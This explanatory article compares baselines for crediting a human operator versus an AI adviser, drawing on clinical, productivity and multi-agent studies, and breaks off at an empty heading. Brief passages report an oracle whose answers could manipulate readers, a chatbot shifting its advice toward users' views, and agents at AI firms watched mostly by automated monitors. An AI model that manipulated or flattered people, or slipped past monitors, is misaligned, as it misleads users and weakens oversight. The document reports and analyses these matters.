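# Counterfactual baselines for dividing credit between a human and an AI adviser

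## The adviser, the operator and the four comparisons

A counterfactual baseline is an imagined or measured alternative to what actually happened, used to judge how much one party contributed. When a doctor consults an AI system, treats a patient and sees the patient recover, the recovery alone does not show whether the doctor or the system made the difference. That depends on what would have happened otherwise. The doctor might have decided without the system, or the hospital might have followed the system's recommendation without a doctor reviewing it. Somebody might have picked a treatment at random, or the patient might have received the hospital's routine treatment. Comparing the same recovery with each of these four alternatives can lead to four different judgments about who contributed what.

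### From question to outcome

The AI adviser answers questions or makes recommendations but does not itself act. Writers on AI safety call such a system an oracle. The operator is the human who questions the adviser and then accepts, changes or rejects its recommendation. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. The joint outcome is what the adviser and operator bring about together through the resulting action.

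Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, express this chain in symbols for a trial of risk recommendations at bail hearings. Let Z be 1 if the human sees the AI's recommendation and 0 if not. Then D(1) is the human's decision with the recommendation, D(0) the decision without it, and Y(d) the outcome that follows decision d. The observed outcome is Y(D(Z)). Z appears only inside D, so the recommendation is assumed to affect the outcome only through the human's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told the arrestee what the AI recommended and the arrestee behaved differently as a result.

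Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers, because people read them and act. Their example is a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers see the forecast, and the company's profit then becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, ends up at 7.8. The forecast would have been exactly right if nobody had read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke want an oracle to predict what would happen in that case, so their "counterfactual oracle" is rewarded only on the rare occasions when the system hides its answer from everyone. It therefore has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers.

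Outside the laboratory, the operator can contribute very little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them as written. A few returned to express regret ("it wasn't me"). Severe cases of what the study calls disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, put the monthly users of conversational AI at more than a billion. Typing the text oneself doesn't settle who directed the work, either. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from the AI.

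### Credit, steering and blame

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. In his 1973 theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis took a cause to be something that makes a difference "from what would have happened without it". The statistician Paul Holland adds in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. If Y_t(u) is the result for case u under treatment t, and Y_c(u) is the result for the same case under the alternative c, the effect is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). So the question "How much did the AI contribute?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative.

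Credit, in what follows, is the difference in value between the joint outcome and a baseline, assigned to a party. It can be negative. Steering is a change in which action or outcome occurs, whether or not the change is an improvement. The two come apart easily. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and let them revise. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations passed into the final portfolios. People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with higher expected returns and more risk, but the experiment detected no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. So the choice of recommendation steered the portfolios without making them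 detectably better by that measure. (Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it leaves open what the AI added over no advice at all.)

Advice can also steer people toward worse decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the AI listed treatments to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing such a plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, though this version changed behaviour little overall.

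Praise and blame are a separate question. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, begin with a counterfactual measure in which an action is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than a reference action would. They deliberately depart from this measure when an AI gets a case wrong without flagging it for human review and the human would have got it wrong too. Flagging the case would have changed nothing, but they still hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, because such a system ought to ask for help when help might matter. One may reject that standard, but it concerns duties and cannot be derived by comparing outcomes. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that a record of who contributed what is evidence for a decision about accountability but cannot settle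 it.

### Four baselines on one example

Suppose an operator and an AI adviser choose treatments for a hundred patients, and let the value of an arrangement be the number of patients who recover.

The human-alone baseline, v(H), is 60, the number of patients who recover when the operator decides without the AI's advice. The unchecked-AI baseline, v(A), is 80, the number who recover if the hospital carries out every AI recommendation with no human check. When the operator and the AI work together, 90 recover, so v(HA) = 90. The random baseline is the result of drawing each patient's treatment at random from a stated set of options. Here it is 10, as it would be if there were ten options and one right answer for each patient. The default baseline is the result of inaction, existing practice or some other fixed rule that needs neither party's judgement. Here it is 50, the number cured by the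 hospital's routine treatment. The symbol v0 stands for the value without either party, so it is 10 if random choice replaces them and 50 if the default does.

| Who leaves | What comes in instead | Value left | Difference from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI adviser | The operator's own judgement | 60 | 30, credit to the AI |
| The operator | Automatic acceptance of the recommendation | 80 | 10, credit to the operator |
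| Both | A random action | 10 | 80, credit to the pair |
| Both | The routine treatment | 50 | 40, credit to the pair |

The AI adds 30 to the human, and the human adds 10 to the AI. These credits sum to 40, which equals the pair's gain over the default only by coincidence. The pair's gain over chance is 80, and the two credits fall 40 short of it because of interaction, the part of a joint result that is not the sum of what each party would add separately.

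*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names the patterns that can arise. Augmentation means that AI assistance improves the human's decisions, and impairment means that it degrades them. Automation means that the AI should replace the human entirely, and complementarity means that the assisted human outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. The running example is a case of complementarity. If the joint result were 75 instead of 90, the AI would still get a credit of 15 over the human alone, but the operator's credit would drop to −5 because the human check would lead to five fewer recoveries than the AI alone.

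### Removing a party and choosing its replacement

The table combines two decisions, which party to remove and what to put in its place. The human-alone and unchecked-AI baselines specify which party is removed, while the random and default baselines specify only the replacement. In the table, a random action or a default replaces the whole arrangement, so the comparison measures the human and the AI together. If a vendor announces that AI-assisted doctors beat chance by 80 patients in a hundred, for example, that result belongs to the doctor and software jointly and doesn't justify crediting the 80 to the software. To divide credit, the replacement has to take one party's place while the other stays.

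Engineers who train teams of software agents met this problem early, since a team often learns from a single shared reward. Their usual answer is the difference reward, which Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write as

ΔRⁱ = R(s, a) − R(s, ⟨a⁻ⁱ, cⁱ⟩).

Here s is the situation, a is what the whole team did, a⁻ⁱ is what everyone except agent i did, and cⁱ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. The formula shows both decisions, with i marking whose action is removed and c marking what replaces it. Castellini and colleagues warn that the choice of c can be problematic. The "aristocrat utility" avoids choosing a single default by averaging over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an older variant, the "wonderful life utility", as comparing the world with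 one in which the agent "had never existed". The calculation sets the agent's action to an arbitrary fixed value, zero in that paper, so it still needs a default action.

The pair of agents in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is probably the most similar to the adviser and the operator. A "Solver" reads the output of a "Thinker" before answering. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the reward the Solver earns on the same question without the Thinker's output. If the Solver is a human, this credit is v(HA) − v(H).

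The same choice arises inside a single predictive model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 methods that explain a model's prediction by removing some of its inputs, such as a patient's age. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the methods replace it with a zero, a default value or random draws from a distribution, or in some cases use a separate model that never had the input. McDonnell, in *The Non-occurrence of Events*, observes that philosophical accounts of causation based on counterfactuals also depend on what it takes for an event not to occur, and that few people have looked into this.

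A party's credit can change depending on what replaces it. If the operator is replaced by a rule that accepts every recommendation, the operator's credit is 10. If a coin flip instead decides between the recommendation and a random treatment, the average number of cures is half of 80 plus half of 10, or 45, and the operator's credit is also 45. Similarly, if the adviser is replaced by random recommendations rather than by no advice, and the operator follows some of them so that recoveries fall to, say, 55, the AI's credit rises from 30 to 35, because the bad advice leaves the operator worse off than no advice would.

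Whatever replacement is chosen, the subtraction treats the recommendation as something the AI would have produced anyway, and in conversation that may be false. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, some of them after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5. When asked directly for its own decision, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 queries. In the chats where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. The researchers attribute this to the model accommodating the user's perspective. An unchecked-AI baseline for this task would therefore depend heavily on whether it used the £97 the model gives on its own or a figure the operator had already helped to shape.

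### One case and the average of many

The 60, 80 and 90 are totals over a hundred patients. Questions about credit often concern one patient, and we can learn much less from the totals about a single case. The obstacle is what Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for the same case, since the patient either had a doctor with AI advice or did not. Sometimes we can try the two conditions in turn, as with a light switch, provided that the first trial does not affect the second. An operator who has read the recommendation does not meet that condition, because she still knows what it was when she is asked to decide as if without it.

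If the advice is given in some cases and withheld in others at random, the difference between the two groups' average results estimates its average effect. In the example, the advice raises recoveries from 60 to 90 per hundred patients, but that average is compatible with different effects on individual patients. The advice could have rescued 30 patients whom the operator alone would have lost and harmed nobody, or rescued 40 and prevented 10 others from recovering. Even a patient who recovered after the operator accepted a correct recommendation may be one whom the operator would have treated correctly anyway, in which case the AI's credit for that recovery, against the human-alone baseline, is zero.

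Researchers can replay events exactly in a simulator, but not in a hospital. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated wildfire in which a researcher can save any moment, including the state of the random number generator, and replay it with one agent's action removed or replaced. Replaying a single step with and without an agent's firefighting gives that agent's immediate contribution exactly. Estimating an action's effects through to the end of the fire is harder. In the one check that used 256 replays per action, the estimates were still too noisy to rank an agent's possible actions, but they were good enough to show that four trained networks assigned credit badly. The networks predicted the team's overall result well, accounting for about 90% of its variation, but the credit they assigned to individual actions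 was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay.

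## Comparing with the human acting without AI advice

Outside a simulator, nobody can replay a decision with the advice removed, so evidence about the operator alone has to come from other cases. The credit this baseline gives the AI adviser is

AI credit = v(HA) − v(H).

For the hundred patients described earlier, the difference is 90 − 60 = 30. The most direct way to estimate it is an experiment that randomises, for each case, whether the operator sees the recommendation. If operators chose when to consult the AI, they might do so mainly on their hardest cases, which would tend to turn out worse with or without advice.

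The researcher usually controls whether advice is available but leaves the operator free to ignore it, so v(HA) is the value of a human with access to an AI. The subtraction also depends heavily on the assumption that advice on one case doesn't change how the operator handles the next.

### From an average to a single case

An average gain of 30 recoveries is compatible with 30 to 40 rescues, since the operator alone loses only 40 patients. So the chance that the advice made the difference for a randomly chosen patient among the 90 who recovered with it is between 33% and 44%. A bigger experiment would estimate the 60 and the 90 more precisely, but it would not eliminate this uncertainty.

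Qi, Schölkopf and Jin get verdicts on single cases by assuming more. They describe the whole arrangement with a structural causal model, a set of equations that fixes the AI's output, the human's judgement and the final decision once the background conditions are given. One can then hold a case's background conditions fixed and swap the policy. Under the actual policy, a, the AI decides when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it is not. Under the reference policy, a′, the human decides everything. The overall blame for adopting a is

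δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(error | a) − P(error | a′)}.

Because of the maximum, a system that makes fewer errors than the human alone gets no blame, but it gets no credit either. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also allow the blame to be reduced if the system makes decisions cheaper.

They ask whether a particular error would also have occurred under the human-only policy, and call it "inevitable" if so and "avoidable" if not. Responsibility then depends on that answer and on whether the AI flagged the case for human review. They tried this on 5,863 chest X-rays, each labelled as pneumonia or normal. A small neural network served as the AI, and a stronger network, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor.

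| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray study |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 73 |

The F1-score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.896 for the "doctor" alone and 0.831 for the combined system. The table is possible because the "doctor" is a network, which one can run on every image, including those the AI decided by itself. A real doctor would have to read every image as well, and might not give the same answer twice.

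The AI and its designer are held responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although 83 of those would have happened anyway. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that an AI ought to ask for help when help might matter. Their argument has some merit, because the AI cannot know in advance which cases the doctor would also get wrong, and excusing it afterwards makes blame a matter of luck. But a hospital that scrapped the AI to eliminate 156 errors would eliminate only 73. It would also bring back any errors the AI had prevented, which the table leaves out.

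Weighting each error by its chance of mattering accommodates the defence without inflating the total. The stand-in doctor would have been right in 73 (47%) of the 156 cases that the AI got wrong without asking, so at the moment of decision, failing to flag one of these errors had roughly an even chance of mattering. If each of the 156 cases counts as 0.47 of an error, the total is still 73, and the AI's blame in a single case no longer depends on whether the doctor happened to share its mistake.

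A further complication partly favours Qi, Schölkopf and Jin. In their model, the reviewing human sees both the X-ray and the AI's output. A doctor who would miss the pneumonia on her own might catch it after learning that the AI was unsure, so flagging the case could sometimes prevent an "inevitable" error.

The scheme fits an AI adviser less well. An adviser never acts, so every case reaches the human and the unflagged row is empty. The scheme holds the operator responsible for errors she would have made without the AI, and the AI and its designer responsible for the rest. An operator who accepts a terrible recommendation against her better judgement therefore carries no responsibility. The reason given for blaming the AI, that it could have prevented the error by asking a human, doesn't apply either, because the human was already involved.

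### When people will not work without the AI

An experiment needs people who are willing to do without the AI, and in software development they are becoming hard to find. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such an experiment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI tools. The measure was

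S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A negative S means AI saves time. S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so tasks took longer with AI and the AI's credit was negative. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Although they had just done about half of their tasks without AI, they misjudged the difference by about 40 percentage points.

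The first trial used tools from early 2025, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. To get newer figures, METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because some developers and tasks are missing from them. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though the pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without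 it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Leaving even one task out of a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The average over all ten is 2 hours with AI and 3.8 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a similar pattern among the tasks that were included. The average speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%, though the largest of 57 noisy estimates is probably partly due to luck.

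METR has since tried several substitutes for the missing baseline. In an exploratory analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, which implied time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR leans towards thinking this is because they had corrected for the earlier finding that developers overestimate the gain.

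The newest results use an older AI, rather than no AI, as the baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports an experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Fixing the task stops participants from withholding tasks they dislike. But because everyone had an AI, the 1.8 measures the credit of a newer adviser over an older one and cannot be compared with the 19% from early 2025.

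METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a whole company, where an experiment of this kind would be harder still. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The baseline is the same company at an earlier date. Other things also changed in the meantime, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance, and tentatively put it at about 80%. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

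### Which tasks the human would have done

Even a perfect record of how fast people work without AI would not settle which baseline to use, because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that take an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

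Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes her 33% more productive. Her new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, which makes her 50% more productive. Both figures compare her with herself working without AI, the first on the tasks she used to choose and the second on the tasks she chooses now. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of her work lies between the two. If AI instead cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, the figures are further apart, at 67% for the old workload, 124% for value and 200% for the new workload.

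People are likely to produce the new-task figure when they look at finished work and ask how long it would have taken them by hand, though often they would never have done it by hand. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates for the developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of the developers' code might not have been worth writing without AI, in which case the hours apparently saved overstate the gain in productivity.

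### The human who has lost the AI

Using an AI may also change how well people work without it. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the AI was randomly on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

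| Period | AI during the examination | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | None | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Three months after introduction | Off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Three months after introduction | On | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The AI's credit is about +3 percentage points if the baseline is the same doctors on their AI-free days, and about −3 if it is the same doctors before they had the AI. Samples of this size could produce either gap by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 6-point drop from the earlier human baseline to the later one, which has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

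It is less clear whether the AI caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it. But Poland had suspended its screening programme in the meantime, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the centres' caseload nearly doubled. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

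van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors draw attention to randomised trials of the technology. If doctors in a trial's control group also use the AI on other days, they may detect less than they once did, and the trial will exaggerate the AI's benefit. The coin toss cannot correct this, because the advice on some patients has changed how the doctor examines the rest.

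A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 29.7% before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it entirely, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI is removed. Although the average barely changed, six endoscopists found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and five found more. Some of that variation is surely noise, as a few of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

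"The human without AI" can mean someone who never had it, someone who has it on other days or someone who used to have it. Which one to use depends on the decision. A hospital considering its first AI system should use its current doctors' performance, before any exposure to AI, as the baseline. If it already owns the system and is deciding whether to switch it on for the next patient, the relevant baseline is how its doctors perform on a day without AI. If it is thinking of giving the system up, it needs to know how they would perform some months after losing it. The AI-free day is a flawed general measure of the AI's merit, because if the AI makes doctors worse without it and their results with it stay the same, the AI gets more credit. This error is the opposite of the one in METR's second trial, where the missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was.

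### When the human would have succeeded anyway

The main failure of this baseline is that the AI gets no credit for results the operator would have reached alone, however good its advice was. Measuring v(H) perfectly would not fix this. In the example of the hundred patients, the AI's recommendation is right for 80 and the operator alone would cure 60, so the two must overlap on at least 40, or half of the AI's correct recommendations. The AI gets no credit for those patients, even if the operator read its recommendation first and simply followed it. It would have received the same credit if it had been wrong about them and the operator had overridden it every time.

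The AI's credit therefore depends heavily on whom it advises. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI and in 39.5% with it. The experienced ones, using the same software, went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which is not a significant change. The experienced doctors may have spotted the polyps before the AI marked them, which would make its marks correct but redundant. Such redundancy is a problem for any comparison that removes one party at a time. But Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use the AI, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Either explanation would give the AI about zero credit, and distinguishing them would require a record of what the doctors had noticed before the software marked it.

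## Comparing with the AI's recommendation carried out unchecked

To credit the operator, the comparison has to keep the AI and drop the human check:

human credit = v(HA) − v(A).

For the hundred patients, the operator's credit is 90 − 80 = 10. When she accepts a recommendation, the patient gets the same treatment with or without her check, so all of her credit comes from overrides. If every decision is either right or wrong, her credit is the number of wrong recommendations she corrects minus the number of right ones she replaces with wrong decisions. The 10 could come from 10 good overrides and no bad ones, or from as many as 20 good and 10 bad, since the AI is wrong about only 20 patients.

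### Counting the overrides

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published counts that allow this calculation. They gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered unaided. They then saw the answer from an AI called CORA, with the medical texts it cited, and could change their own answers. Out of 736 decisions, the physicians got 521 right on their own and 608 after seeing CORA's answer. CORA's answer was right in 644.

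The AI's credit over the human-alone baseline is 11.8 percentage points, and the physicians' credit over the unchecked AI is −4.9 points. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones. In six of those 67 cases, the physician had first given the same correct answer as CORA and then abandoned it. Some of the AI's 11.8 points may belong to the physicians, because everyone got a second look at the question and Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice.

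It helps to split the operator's credit into rates. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share q of cases, the operator turns a share c of the wrong recommendations into right decisions, and she spoils a share f of the right ones. Then

human credit = qc − (1 − q)f.

In the skin study, q was 12.5%, c was 34% and f was 10%. With the same c and f, the physicians would have broken even if CORA had been wrong about 24% of the time. An operator's credit can therefore turn negative because the AI improved, even if she works as before. c would probably fall as well, since a better AI's errors are likely to be harder to spot.

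Other medical trials also find that the AI helps the doctor, but not that the doctor improves on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but were not shown to beat the AI alone. This is weaker evidence against the doctors' contribution than a negative credit would be, because a small positive credit could have gone undetected.

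### When there is nothing to catch

A check that never overrides scores exactly zero. An operator who approves everything without reading it gets this score, and so does a careful operator who would have caught any bad recommendation but never received one. If one recommendation in a thousand is dangerous, a batch of a hundred has about a 90% chance of containing none, and on such a batch the two operators look identical. In the formula, q is zero and c drops out. (One can also measure in bits how far a check narrows the possible actions, but that requires a random baseline.)

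A researcher can measure c by planting errors. She replaces some of the AI's recommendations, chosen at random, with wrong ones, without telling the operator which, and counts how many the operator corrects. The unchanged recommendations show how often the operator wrongly overrides good advice. With a separate audit of how often the AI itself is wrong, she can work out the value of the check, even for an AI that has made no mistakes recently. In a working hospital, somebody would also have to stop the planted errors from reaching patients.

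*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how well 44 physicians in Pakistan made diagnoses in 2025 when some of the AI's advice was wrong. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with errors. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, the physicians still got about 62% of those cases right, or 54% on the trial's adjusted estimate. These figures probably overstate how often physicians caught the errors, because according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of participants consulted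 ChatGPT at all, and the rest never saw the bad advice.

Radiologists did worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% and 45.5% respectively when it was wrong.

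These tests planted errors in 30% or 50% of the relevant cases. People who see errors that often may become more suspicious than people who see one in a thousand, so c could be lower in ordinary work. How the error is presented also matters. In the skin study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, but planting an error without any supporting material could well make the test too easy.

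Inside AI companies, a planted error might never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do and leave most of it to automated monitors. Planting errors there would mainly test how well the monitors catch them.

### Removing the check or removing the human

In the skin study, the researchers fixed the questions in advance, so the physicians had no influence on what CORA recommended. In a conversation, the operator also decides what to ask and what to mention. "The AI without the human" can then mean either carrying out the AI's answer to the human's question without a final check, or removing the human altogether and giving the AI the full case.

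*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford trial that shows how much these readings can differ. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

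| Who named the conditions | Answers with at least one relevant condition | Users' credit against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | below −60 points |
| Models in conversation with users | 68.6% on average (65.7% to 73.2%) | below −34 points |
| Users with a model, in their final answers | under 34.5% | |
| Control group, without a model | 47% | |

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people with models. The 47% figure for the control group comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and is consistent with that ratio. Together, the two figures would put the people with models at about 33.5%.

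If the baseline removes the human altogether, the users' credit is about −60 points. If it removes only the final check, their credit is about −34. The AI's credit over the human-alone baseline is about −13. Both parties get negative credit because people and models together did worse than either did alone.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, so the 94.9% measures how well the models do when given a doctor's description. A hospital that can pass complete records to an AI might reasonably use that figure. Someone at home with a headache has no such description, so removing her from the process also removes the AI's source of information.

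The 68.6% has a different problem, which is that an answer counted as correct if it contained one relevant condition, however many wrong ones came with it. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant, but users could have scored 68.6% by copying them all. Users instead listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which a slightly higher share, 38.7%, were relevant. Part of the 34-point gap therefore comes from users giving shorter answers.

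The choice of what to do avoids this problem because it allows only one answer. Given the full scenario, the models chose correctly 56.3% of the time. Users with models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. So on the question that matters most for the patient's safety, the gap between these users and the AI given the full scenario is about 12 points, far less than 60.

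### Symptoms left out and questions not asked

The two readings differ by about 26 points, the gap between what the models could name from the full scenario and what they named in conversation. Under the second reading, the user is responsible for the whole gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user added symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, and gave no further information in the other 9.

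In one conversation about gallstones, the user did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, which is why doctors interview them, and Bean and colleagues expect an AI that advises patients to need similar skills. If the user would have answered a question about the pain, and the model would have used the answer, either of them could have prevented the failure. We would attribute the failure to the user if we compared the conversation with one in which the user mentions everything, but to the model if we compared it with one in which the model asks.

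The models are responsible for some of the 26 points on any interpretation. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

A further experiment replaced the human users with GPT-4o. The simulated patient had the whole scenario and was told to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and show no medical knowledge of its own. Its final answers named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. About 34 of the 60 points were therefore lost without any human involved, which suggests that much of the loss comes from passing a case through a conversation. The experiment does not show whether the patient's side or the adviser's side caused this loss, and the simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people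 did on a given scenario.

To separate the two, one would keep the users' messages and swap in a model that asks more questions, or keep the model and give users a checklist of symptoms. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) does something close to the checklist test with professionals. Models receive the same published cases alone, after helpful context from an expert clinician, and after misleading context. As the title indicates, the input pushed them toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. An operator who supplies good context can therefore deserve credit even if she never overrides anything, but this credit appears only under the second reading of v(A), because the first includes her input in both terms of the subtraction and it cancels out.

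The Oxford conversations took place between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit, so the 26 and 34 points are not estimates for current systems.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

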